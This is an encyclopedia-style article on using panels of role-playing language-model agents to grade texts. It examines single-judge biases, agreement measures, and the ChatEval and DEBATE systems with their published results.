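# Multi-agent debate among role-playing language models as an evaluation method

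## How a language model is used as a judge, and why a panel was tried

Multi-agent debate, as an evaluation method, grades texts with several copies of a language model instead of one. Each copy, called an agent, is given a character, a job or an opinion to defend. The agents read the same text, comment on it and on each other's comments, and then score it. The texts are usually summaries, chatbot replies or translations, which a program cannot check against an answer key because many different outputs can be good. Researchers began using the method in 2023, hoping that a group of differing judges would come closer to human opinion than a single judge.

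### One model as the judge

A language model can grade a text because it follows written instructions. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the text, C is everything else in the prompt and ŷ is the verdict. For a news summary, C might hold the article, a definition of the quality being graded, a scale from 1 to 5 and a required format for the answer. Many prompts also ask for reasoning before the score. The model can use only the prompt and what it learned in training.

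Verdicts come in two main forms. In pairwise comparison, the model sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, also called pointwise scoring, it gives one text a numerical score. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the study that popularised the practice, point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments when there are many systems, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes. In both forms, the prompt can specify an overall verdict or a verdict on one quality of the text, called a dimension. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, lists fluency, correctness, relevance, factuality and adherence to instructions as typical dimensions.

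An evaluator is considered good if its scores correlate with human ratings. SummEval, a dataset used throughout this literature, pairs 1,600 summaries with human scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Zheng and colleagues had six chat models answer 80 two-turn questions (the MT-Bench set) and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Since people disagree on roughly a third of the comparisons, a perfect match with any one rater is not a sensible target.

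### What goes wrong with a single judge

A judge model with position bias tends to favour the answer in a particular position. One with verbosity bias tends to favour the longer answer, even when the extra length adds nothing. One with self-preference, also called self-enhancement bias, tends to favour text it produced.

Position bias is the easiest to demonstrate, by swapping the two answers and checking whether the judge still prefers the same one. When Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 23.8%. Current judges vary widely. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them and measured how far the first slot's share of wins differed from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small model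 Qwen 3 8B.

Position bias also depends on the task. In that study, which used chatbot answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a mild bias of 0.041. When the same model judged SummEval's summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of its verdicts depended on the order, of which 794 consistently favoured the second slot and one the first. With long texts, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict after a swap on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset of *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). Eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising inside chatbot answers, had a mean swap error of 31.4%. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found position bias close to zero in five models, but it used two identical answers and allowed a tie, a test that the judges of 2023 already passed. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), the comparisons that account for most of the measured inconsistency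 are often the ones that matter least for ranking systems.

Two recent studies of length bias got different results, but they measured different things. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the verdict over ordinary pairs of answers and found a correlation below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length, so an unbiased judge should call a tie between the two versions. The score was the share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the short version at −0.12. Formatting had an even larger effect, with four of Soumik's five judges strongly favouring an answer with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content.

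Self-preference is the hardest bias to establish, since a strong model's own answers may really be better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse, and then replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer. Most of the apparent favouritism remained, which means that it came from the judge's uncertainty on hard questions rather than from having written the answer. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own worse answer with an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave another model's. Several models still show some self-preference, and studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) find that it can extend to other models of the same family.

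Running the same judge again does not fix any of these problems. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias in the study by Norman and colleagues, yet it scored 0.992 for repeatability, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. The usual fix is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik combined this with a list of scored criteria and step-by-step reasoning, and agreement with human votes rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This takes two model calls, while a panel of three agents who each speak in two rounds takes six, so the panel has to outperform the improved single judge to justify the extra calls.

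### How researchers measure agreement with people

Studies of panels report their results in several different measures, and the choice can change the impression considerably.

| Measure | What it computes | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that match the human label | 1 is perfect; a lazy judge scores high if one label is common |
| Balanced accuracy | Accuracy within each label, averaged over the labels | With two labels, 0.5 is guessing |
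| Cohen's kappa (κ) | Agreement beyond what chance would give two raters | 0 is chance level, 1 is perfect |
| Spearman correlation (ρ) | Correlation between two rankings of the same texts | 1 is the same order, 0 no relation, −1 the reverse order |
| Kendall correlation (τ) | Share of text pairs in the same order minus share in the opposite order (ignoring ties) | Same end points as Spearman, usually a smaller number |
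| Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | Square root of the average squared gap between judge's score and human score | Typical error in points of the scale; lower is better |
| Krippendorff's alpha (α) | One minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement | Like kappa, but for any number of raters and for graded scales |

An example shows why accuracy alone misleads. Suppose people label 100 summaries and find 80 faithful to their articles and 20 unfaithful. A judge calls 90 of them faithful: 75 of the truly faithful ones and 15 of the unfaithful ones. It therefore matches the human label on 75 + 5 = 80 summaries, an observed agreement p_o of 0.80. Two raters who handed out their labels blindly at these rates would both say "faithful" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 and both "unfaithful" with probability 0.2 × 0.1, so chance agreement p_e is 0.74. Then

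κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23.

The judge correctly identified 75 of 80 faithful summaries but only 5 of 20 unfaithful ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of (0.94 + 0.25) / 2 ≈ 0.59. Labeling every summary "faithful" would also give 80% accuracy, but with a kappa of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing judges because a judge does not score higher on it just because one label is frequent.

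Published percentages also warrant suspicion. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% agreement had a kappa near 0.48. Chance explains only part of that gap, although they attribute the gap to it, because 85% agreement with their own chance rate of one third would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their percentage also leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie, whereas kappa appears to cover all three labels, and judges and people disagree most easily on ties.

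The correlations don't detect a constant error, so a judge that scores every summary exactly one point too high has a perfect Spearman correlation and an RMSE of 1. A judge that does well on one dataset may also do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the correct one of two answers.

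### Where the idea of a panel came from

One source is ordinary practice in human annotation. As Yu notes, projects that need reliable ratings employ several annotators so that one person's bias or carelessness does not decide the result. The statistics behind this are simple. If each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the average of their scores has error variance

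σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r].

With three judges whose errors are unrelated, the variance of their average score falls to a third of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.8, it falls only to 0.87 of that value, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.8. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share. Copies of one model with the same prompt are about as correlated as judges can be, so a panel of copies needs something to make their errors differ, and assigned roles are meant to do this.

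The other source is a pair of papers from May 2023 in which models debated to solve problems. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of ChatGPT answer a question separately. They then pasted the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asked for an updated answer. In one example, the copies had to count the gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answered 225 and the other 595. After reading the other's solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595, which is correct.

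Three agents debating for two rounds reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote among the agents. On school mathematics, debate reached 85.0%, the vote 81.0% and a single agent 77.0%, but debate's lead over voting is within the margins of error. The agents had no distinct roles and readily adopted one another's answers. Du and colleagues got longer debates and better answers with prompts that made each agent keep to its own solution.

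Liang and colleagues (2023) found that a model asked to review its own answer tends to confirm it, right or wrong, which they called "degeneration of thought". To counter this, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* has an affirmative debater answer first and a negative debater who is told to disagree. A third agent, the judge, ends the debate or extracts an answer from it. One test question asks how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around another circle of three times its radius. The intuitive answer is 3, and the model remained confident in it after reviewing its own work. The negative debater pointed out that travelling around the larger circle adds a turn, which makes 4. On 200 such trick questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% on its own, 29.5% with a majority vote over repeated samples, and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% without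 debate. Liang and colleagues also found that the judge favoured the debater that ran on the same model.

Later in 2023, ChatEval applied the debate procedure to grading instead of problem solving. Grades are harder to check than solutions. The agent that answered 595 gems can show its working, and anyone who follows it will see that 225 is wrong. An agent that gives a summary a 4 for coherence has no comparable way to prove that another agent's 3 is wrong, and either score can only be checked against human ratings. When two graders come to agree, one may have noticed a real flaw that the other missed, or one may simply have given in.

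### Making agents differ and combining their verdicts

Designers can make copies of a model behave differently by giving them a persona, a functional role or a stance. A persona is a description of who the agent is and what it cares about, such as a preschool teacher or a stern critic. A functional role is a job in the procedure, such as proposing a score, looking for faults in it, or moderating and deciding when to stop. A stance is a verdict or leaning that the agent must start from, for instance that the summary is unfaithful. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, treats stance as part of persona, along with background and personality. It is still useful to separate the two, because an agent playing a preschool teacher may reach any verdict, whereas a stance fixes the agent's opening verdict before it reads the text. Designers can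 also combine these methods, as with a "devil's advocate", which has both a job and a stance.

Motger and colleagues counted 151 debate designs, for problem solving as well as grading, and found that just over half (53.6%) gave the agents no persona beyond the task prompt. Another 28.5% used personas handwritten by the designers, and 17.9% generated them automatically. In 81.5% of the designs, all agents ran on the same underlying model. Building the panel from different models instead adds diversity without role-play.

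The agents' verdicts must then be combined into one result. In independent voting, the agents never see each other's output, and a fixed rule such as a majority or an average merges their scores. In discussion, each agent reads what the others wrote and may revise its verdict before the scores are merged. Voting preserves whatever independence the agents had, which lowers the variance of the combined score according to the variance formula. Discussion reduces that independence, but one agent's good objection may correct the others. You et al. make a similar distinction in their survey, where agents that repeat the same overall scoring task under different persona names, without using each other's findings, do not count as a multi-agent judge.

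### Panels among evaluators in 2026

Most studies of debate still concern reasoning problems with checkable answers rather than grading. Motger and colleagues sort the field into seven groups of tasks, one of which is evaluation. Debate is one of the older techniques for automatic evaluation and is still an active one. In the January 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues presented panels as a remedy for the biases of single judges, and distinguished groups that seek a consensus from groups that divide the work. The November version gives much more space to judges that run code, search the web or draw up criteria for the case at hand.

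Opinion on the benefits has become less favorable. Yu wrote in an August 2025 review that the leading debate systems had all been reported to agree with people more closely than single judges did. You and colleagues filled gaps in the published results with their own runs and found no uniform advantage for multi-step judges on three shared benchmarks. On JudgeBench, a system that has separate agents each check one aspect and then adds up their approvals scored 44.8%, while three single models specially trained for judging scored between 64.6% and 67.7%. These systems differ in models and training as well as procedure, and the table includes no panel whose members discuss their judgments. You and colleagues found no shared benchmark that spans the grading of summaries, dialogue and stories, and developers report results on whichever datasets their own line of work has used.

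## ChatEval: referees with written personas

ChatEval has a panel of agents discuss texts before comparing or scoring them. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in August 2023, three months after the papers on debate for problem solving. They wanted to automate a team of human annotators, and they gave each "referee" its own persona. For the 2024 ICLR conference, they reran the main experiments and added a panel without discussion as a control. The revised paper (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also drops or changes some of the earlier results.

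### One prompt with a slot for the role

All the agents share one prompt template with six slots. The first three slots hold a question and two answers to it, from "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2". They are followed by fixed instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and to give each assistant an overall score from 1 to 10. Up to this point, the template is close to a common prompt for single judges. ChatEval adds a sentence about other referees who have the same task, then slots for the discussion so far, the role description and the agent's name. The single judge in the experiments uses the same template without the discussion and the role.

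Chan and colleagues wrote five role descriptions.

| Persona | Interest or expertise | Part in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| General Public | The story, and updates on the investigation | Think critically and choose the better answer first |
| Critic | Fluent writing, clear sentences and good wording in summaries | Question the others' judgments, and offer an alternative if the answers are level |
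| News Author | Consistency with the original article | Help the others decide |
| Psychologist | Human behavior and mental processes | Help the others decide |
| Scientist | Scientific method, critical thinking, problem solving | Help the others decide |

These descriptions mix personas with functional roles. The Critic has a set of interests, but it is also the only agent on the panel with the job of challenging the others. None of the five is assigned a stance. All the agents in a panel run on the same model, either GPT-4 or ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), at temperature 0, which makes the output nearly the same on every run.

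### Who reads what, and when

Chan and colleagues tried three ways of running the discussion, which they call communication strategies. The strategies differ only in what goes into each agent's discussion slot.

1. In *one-by-one*, the agents speak in a fixed order. The program adds each message to the other agents' histories immediately, so the second agent reads the first agent's opinion before giving its own.
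2. In *simultaneous-talk*, all the agents write their messages for the round without seeing one another's. The program collects the messages in a buffer and adds them to every agent's history at the end of the round. Nobody gains an advantage by speaking first.
3. In *simultaneous-talk-with-summarizer*, another copy of the model condenses the messages at the end of each round, and the agents read the summary instead of the full text.

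The pseudocode in the paper does not quite match these descriptions. In the one-by-one algorithm, a message goes only to the speaker and those after it, and a further condition excludes the first agent altogether. If the algorithm were followed literally, the first agent would never read anything, although in the published example it replies to both of the others. In the 2023 version of the paper, Chan and colleagues added each summary to the existing history. In the 2024 version, they describe the summary as replacing the history, but the algorithm beside that description still adds it. The difference matters in a long debate because only replacement keeps the prompt short.

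The agents don't have to agree at the end. If the task is to name the better text, a majority vote decides, and if the task is to give scores, the program averages them. The project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *ChatEval* page, shows the prompt for the final round. Each agent must explain its evaluation before giving two scores, with a reminder that they need not match the other referees' scores.

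The same README has a sample result for the question "What are the primary factors that influence consumer behavior?" General Public scores the two answers 8 and 9, and Critic scores both 8. The averages are 8 and 8.5, so Assistant 2 wins. A vote would have produced one verdict for Assistant 2 and one tie, with no majority. With two agents, the choice between averaging and voting can therefore decide the result whenever the agents disagree.

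### A debate about stress advice

In the published example, three agents named Alice, Bob and Carol spend two rounds discussing two answers to "What are the most effective ways to deal with stress?" Assistant 1 lists seven suggestions, including exercise, relaxation, sleep and time with friends. Assistant 2 gives eight, with an introduction and slightly fuller explanations.

Alice at first prefers Assistant 2 for its extra detail. Bob agrees but points out that Assistant 1 is more concise, and asks whether the extra detail makes an answer more helpful. Carol finds the two answers equally consistent with the question and equally valuable. In the second round Alice still leans toward Assistant 2, because more strategies help a reader who wants variety. Bob replies that someone who feels overwhelmed might prefer the shorter list, and Carol agrees with him. The debate ends with the verdict that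 both assistants did equally well, which matches the human label.

Chan and colleagues see four human-like behaviors in this exchange: an opening statement, an alternative proposal, an agent holding its position, and a search for consensus. The first two are easy to find. Bob's question about conciseness adds a consideration missing from Alice's first message, and it works against verbosity bias.

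But Alice makes a factual error, and neither Bob nor Carol checks her claim against the answers. She credits Assistant 2 with going further by mentioning mindfulness and social support, although Assistant 1 also recommends meditation, friends, family and support groups. Her own message lists "connecting with others" among the suggestions the two answers share. Assistant 2's actual additions are progressive muscle relaxation, aromatherapy and massage. The panel reaches the human verdict by weighing detail against brevity, but could have reached it faster by noticing that the lists are nearly the same.

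### Eighty open questions

The first test set has 80 open-ended questions from nine categories, including common sense, counterfactuals and coding. ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, answered each one. The human labels come from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, although Chan and colleagues credit them to another paper. Three of the Wang paper's authors independently marked each pair of answers as a win, tie or loss, and the majority became the reference label.

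The pairs are hard to judge. With a standard prompt, swapping the order of the two answers changed ChatGPT's verdict on 66 of the 80 questions and GPT-4's on 37. The annotators matched the majority label on 68.8%, 76.3% and 70.0% of the questions, an average of 71.7%. This average somewhat overstates their agreement, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority.

In the 2023 paper, two ChatGPT agents speaking in turn for two rounds reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for one ChatGPT judge. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.8%. Both the single judge and the panel saw the answers in both orders, so correcting position bias alone does not explain the gain. The 2024 figures are averages over five runs, shown here with the best automatic method of Wang and colleagues.

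| Method | ChatGPT: accuracy (κ) | GPT-4: accuracy (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 53.7% (0.27) | 60.8% (0.36) |
| Different personas, no discussion | 55.5% (0.29) | 61.5% (0.38) |
| ChatEval | 60.0% (0.30) | 63.8% (0.40) |
| Calibrated single judge (Wang and colleagues) | 58.7% (0.31) | 62.5% (0.37) |

In the first paper, replacing a single judge with a panel raised the number of correct answers on 80 questions from 43 to 48 for ChatGPT and from 49 to 51 for GPT-4. An accuracy of 60% on a sample this small has a 95% margin of error of almost 11 percentage points. Comparing two judges on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions that exactly one judge gets right count. Even so, suppose the ChatGPT panel corrected five of the single judge's mistakes and made no new ones. If neither method were better, a split at least this one-sided would occur with probability 2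 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the panel corrected ten mistakes and made five new ones, which has the same effect on accuracy, the probability would be 0.30. For GPT-4's two-question improvement, the probability is at least 0.5.

The experiment is too small to establish gains of this size. If the two methods differed in correctness on 15 of every 80 questions, a study would need about 370 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point improvement. Running the experiment five times doesn't solve this, because each run uses the same 80 questions. The standard deviations in the 2024 paper, between 0.5 and 1.4 points, therefore measure how much the score varies when the same model judges those questions again, not how much it would vary with other questions.

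The second paper's most useful addition is a panel without discussion, which averages separate judgments made under different role prompts. The panel raised ChatGPT's accuracy by less than two points, while ChatEval raised it by more than six, and Chan and colleagues conclude that the discussion itself is crucial.

Discussion improves kappa less than accuracy. With ChatGPT, ChatEval's kappa is 0.30, against 0.29 without discussion, and each has a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.02. The 2023 paper gave ChatEval's kappa as 0.33, with the same accuracy. The published accuracy and kappa imply a chance agreement of about 0.37 for the panel without discussion and 0.43 for ChatEval, so the discussing agents must have given more of the verdicts that are common among the human labels. That raises accuracy, but kappa corrects for chance agreement, which removes most of the gain. With GPT-4, kappa is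 0.40 with discussion and 0.38 without.

ChatEval's lead over the calibrated single judge is also small. Wang and colleagues asked one model to give its reasons before its scores, sampled it three times with the answers in each order, and averaged the scores. ChatEval beats this method by 1.3 points, or one question, with both ChatGPT and GPT-4, but its kappa with ChatGPT is slightly lower. Chan and colleagues report that the GPT-4 panel cost $12.30 and took 36 minutes for the whole set, while the calibrated judge cost $6.38 and took 10 minutes. Both cost much less than human annotation, which came to $90.

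The ChatGPT results have another problem, which is that ChatGPT wrote one of the two answers in every pair. The ChatGPT panel was therefore grading its own model's work, and all its members would share any self-preference. Chan and colleagues also tested two small open models. Llama2-Chat-7B went from 37.5% to 40.0% with debate, with a kappa of only 0.05. Vicuna-7B improved more, from 45.0% to 52.3%, but a larger Vicuna model wrote the other answer in each pair. The panels did better with all four models tested, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the four results are not independent because they use the same 80 questions and labels.

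### Scores for dialogue replies

In the second test, the referees score replies instead of choosing between answers. The test uses Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about set topics. People rated 360 candidate replies, six for each of 60 conversations. Chan and colleagues compared scores on naturalness, coherence, engagingness, and groundedness (whether the reply uses the facts supplied with the conversation). The table shows the scores' Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

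| Dimension | GPT-4, single | GPT-4, no discussion | GPT-4, ChatEval | ChatGPT, single | ChatGPT, no discussion | ChatGPT, ChatEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.630 | 0.474 | 0.421 | 0.441 |
| Coherence | 0.591 | 0.607 | 0.619 | 0.527 | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Engagingness | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.765 | 0.599 | 0.611 | 0.664 |
| Groundedness | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.722 | 0.576 | 0.661 | 0.602 |
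| Average | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.552 |

With ChatEval, GPT-4's average rises from 0.658 to 0.684, but almost all of the gain comes from naturalness. Over the other three dimensions, the average is 0.700 for the single judge and 0.702 for ChatEval, because the drop in groundedness cancels the small gains in coherence and engagingness. One might have expected discussion to help most with groundedness, since the agents can check whether the facts appear in the reply.

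The pattern differs between the two models. With ChatGPT, debate lowers the correlation for naturalness and coherence and raises it for groundedness, though averaging the model's separate judgments raises it more. Engagingness is the only dimension on which debate improves on both the single judge and the panel without discussion for both models. If the personas or the discussion drew attention to particular qualities of a reply, debate should help on the same dimensions whichever model plays the roles.

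Chan and colleagues also compare ChatEval with G-Eval, a single-judge method in which the model reasons before scoring and the final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. With GPT-4, ChatEval's average correlation is 0.096 higher. But the single judge in their own experiment already scores 0.070 higher than G-Eval, so most of ChatEval's lead comes from something other than debate, such as the prompt. With ChatGPT, G-Eval has the higher correlation, at 0.585 to ChatEval's 0.552.

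### Identical roles, speaking order and panel size

The main evidence for personas comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. Chan and colleagues replaced every role description with the same sentence, which told the agent that it was an "Annotator" and one of the referees. Two ChatGPT agents still spoke in turn for two rounds, but accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.8%, the same as the single judge's, and kappa was 0.25, slightly below the single judge's 0.27.

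The panel that did not discuss completes the four combinations of personas and discussion. The result was about 54% with neither, 55.5% with personas alone, 53.8% with discussion alone, and 60.0% with both. Taken at face value, personas and discussion help mainly in combination. A plausible reason is that when two agents have identical prompts, the second has little to add to what the first has written.

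The conclusion that diverse personas are essential goes further than the ablation supports. The ablation removed the characters, but it also removed the Critic's instruction to question the others, a functional role that might work just as well without a character. It also does not show whether the differences between personas have to be useful or can be arbitrary. An agent told to pay attention to wording may notice things that others miss, or any change in the prompt may be enough to stop the agents from repeating one another. A panel with different but irrelevant personas would have helped to separate these explanations. The drop is again five questions out of 80, with one model.

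There is now little reason to think that agents evaluate better when they take turns than when they speak simultaneously. In 2023, with three ChatGPT agents and two rounds, speaking in turn scored 60% and both simultaneous methods scored 55%, a gap of four questions. In 2024, Chan and colleagues tried more combinations of panel size and number of rounds, and all three methods peaked between 60.0% and 62.5%. The simultaneous method with a summarizer improved slightly more steadily as the debate grew, perhaps because its history stays shorter.

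The 2023 paper also gives two accuracies for what appears to be the same panel. Three agents speaking in turn for two rounds score 60%, with a kappa of 0.33, in the comparison of speaking orders, but 62.5% in the discussion of panel size. The 60% and 0.33 are identical to the result for two agents, so a two-agent result may have been included in the comparison by mistake. The 2024 paper omits the table and reports only the range, so it doesn't settle the matter, and neither does the code's README.

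The 2024 paper is also inconsistent about the default panel, which has two agents in the main text and three personas in a footnote. The costs suggest that the main results come from two agents. The GPT-4 panel cost 4.2 times as much as the single judge, which is about right for the four messages that two agents send if each speaks twice. Three agents would send six.

In the 2023 experiments, accuracy rose with the number of roles up to three or four and fell at five. Each larger panel also contained a new persona, so the changes in accuracy could come from the extra opinion, the particular persona, or both. More rounds brought no clear improvement. Chan and colleagues suspect that the growing history makes the prompt harder for the model to use, and note that the earlier work on problem solving also found that long debates stall or get worse.

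### Personas from another task

The descriptions of three personas, General Public, Critic and News Author, come from *Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation* by Wu, Gong and colleagues (2023), which Chan and colleagues say inspired them. Wu and colleagues were grading summaries of news articles and wanted to cover both objective qualities, such as grammar and correct meaning, and subjective ones, such as whether a summary is comprehensive, succinct and interesting. The personas represent readers who care about different qualities. A member of the public wants to know what happened, a critic looks at the prose, and the journalist who wrote the story cares whether the summary is faithful to it.

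Wu and colleagues noted that other tasks would need other aspects, and they added roles that the model generated for each article to these three fixed ones.

The descriptions in ChatEval still refer to news. General Public is "interested in the story and looking for updates on the investigation", the Critic checks for good wording "in summary writing", and the News Author's job is to "focus on the consistency with the original article". But a question about stress or consumer behavior comes with no story, investigation or article, and the answers are not summaries. This leaves the News Author with no criterion to apply. The other two roles are less affected, since an ordinary reader and a critic of prose can still have opinions about a chatbot's answer.

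There is good evidence that Chan and colleagues used these roles on the open questions anyway. Their appendix prints the role descriptions with the template for this test set, and the footnote in the 2024 paper lists General Public, News Author and Critic as the default roles there. In the README on Ecosyste.ms, the sample judgment on consumer behavior comes from General Public and Critic, in the same two-agent, two-round setup as the paper's main results. According to the Ecosyste.ms page for *ADL 2023 final project*, a student project built on the ChatEval code, the personas are stored in the configuration file for these questions. The README abbreviates the role text, so it confirms which referees took part but not the exact wording of their instructions.

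In that sample, the mismatch does no visible harm, but the personas also have little visible effect. General Public comments on how comprehensive, concise and detailed the answers are, much as the shared part of the prompt requires, and doesn't ask about an investigation. The Critic's evaluation begins with the same sentence, word for word, and then makes the same points about Assistant 2, that it gives useful detail on economic and product factors but may be too long for some readers. It doesn't comment on fluency or wording. Although the Critic had General Public's message in its history and was supposed to question it, the two disagree only by one point in one score.

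This makes the ablation harder to interpret. If the roles helped because each one contributed relevant expertise, roles for news summaries should have worked poorly on general questions. But they did better than identical roles, which suggests that the benefit came from having different prompts or from the Critic's instruction to challenge the others, or that there was little benefit and the five questions were due to chance. The published results are compatible with all three explanations.

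In 2024 Chan and colleagues tried roles that fit the questions. They used separate panels for coding, writing, knowledge and generic questions, with named experts where possible. The coding panel, for instance, included an agent playing Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. The coding, writing and knowledge panels each matched or outperformed the others in their own category, and the generic panel did well overall. We would expect these results if the content of a persona matters. However, the test had only 80 questions in nine categories, or about nine per category on average, so a single question can change a panel's score in a category by about 11 percentage points.

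## DEBATE, CourtEval and D3: roles taken from committees and courtrooms

ChatEval's Critic had both a character and a job, and the experiments could not show which mattered. Three later systems, DEBATE, CourtEval and D3, give most of their agents only a job, such as proposing a score, attacking it, defending it or making the final decision. They take these jobs from committees and courtrooms, where someone is assigned to argue the other side before a decision is final.

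### DEBATE: a scorer and a devil's advocate

*DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) uses three agents: a Scorer that grades the text, a Critic that plays devil's advocate, and a Commander that passes messages between them. The structure comes from a 1997 article by Colin MacDougall and Frances Baum on focus groups, the group interviews that researchers use to collect opinions. Group members may agree without examining alternatives, which psychologists call groupthink, and a devil's advocate argues against the emerging view to prevent this. *DEBATE* cites the article as evidence that a critic improves a group's results, although Ozan Varol (2018) writes that appointed devil's advocates make little difference compared with genuine dissenters.

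The analogy is loose because DEBATE has only one Scorer, so there is no group consensus to break up. The Critic's task is closer to that of Liang and colleagues' negative debater, which was meant to stop a model from simply confirming its first answer.

The procedure is a loop:

1. The Commander sends the Scorer the text, the definition of one dimension and the scale, and asks for a score with reasons.
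2. The Commander forwards the score and the reasons to the Critic.
3. The Critic replies with objections, or with "NO ISSUE", which ends the debate.
4. The Commander passes any objections to the Scorer, which revises its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

The debate also ends after a fixed number of rounds. Either way, the Scorer's latest score is the result, with no vote or averaging. The Commander is needed to carry the history forward because the model retains nothing between calls.

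The role instructions are short and give none of the agents a name, a profession or any interests. The Commander must help to calculate the score and get the others to reason step by step. The Scorer's entire role is "Logically think to score the following sentence." The Critic must play devil's advocate, check whether the score is accurate, and "Try to criticize the score as much as possible." Because the Critic criticizes the score rather than the text, it must argue for a higher score if the first one is harsh.

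The printed Critic prompt does not contain "NO ISSUE", even though the loop depends on it. Three milder versions of the prompt include it as "NO_ISSUES", which a literal search for "NO ISSUE" would miss. The Critic uses the phrase in the published debates, so the working prompt probably contained more than the printed one.

### One summary through the loop

One of those debates is about the fluency of a SummEval summary that describes a dispute between the footballer Andros Townsend and Paul Merson, who had criticized him on Twitter. Human raters gave the summary 5 out of 5.

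The Scorer first gave the summary a 1 because it had names in lower case and a stray space in "his team 's". The Critic called this overly harsh, arguing that the meaning was clear, the errors were minor, and the summary quoted a tweet, where informal writing is normal. The Scorer accepted all three points, adopted "a more lenient perspective" and raised its score to 5, and the Critic replied "NO ISSUE."

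The result matches the human score, but the reasoning is not very convincing. A quoted tweet does little to justify lower-case names in the rest of the summary. The Critic, which was told to criticize as much as possible, accepted a perfect score for a text whose errors both agents had just discussed. When Kim and colleagues ran the same summary with a neutral Critic, that Critic also doubted the score of 1 because the text was readable, but the Scorer only moved to 2, a smaller increase than with the devil's advocate.

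In SummEval, 80.7% of the human fluency scores are 5, so a Critic that argues against any low fluency score will usually be right, even if it ignores the text. In the other published debate, about a chat reply on the UN's ambassador to extraterrestrials, the score also rises, from 1 to the maximum of 3. Yu illustrates the Critic's job with a Scorer that was too lenient, but neither published debate shows a Critic correcting such a Scorer.

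### What the order to attack adds

Kim and colleagues tested DEBATE on SummEval and on the 360 Topical-Chat replies. They compared it with G-Eval, with their rerun of ChatEval, and with a panel that differs from DEBATE only in the Critic's prompt. In that panel, the Critic is asked whether the score is "really accurate" and may accept it. The table shows average Spearman correlations with human scores.

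| Evaluator | SummEval, GPT-4 | SummEval, GPT-3.5 | Topical-Chat, GPT-4 | Topical-Chat, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval (single judge) | 0.533 | 0.387 | 0.623 | 0.394 |
| ChatEval | 0.528 | not tested | 0.653 | not tested |
| Panel with neutral Critic | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.649 | 0.363 |
| DEBATE | 0.597 | 0.472 | 0.729 | 0.452 |

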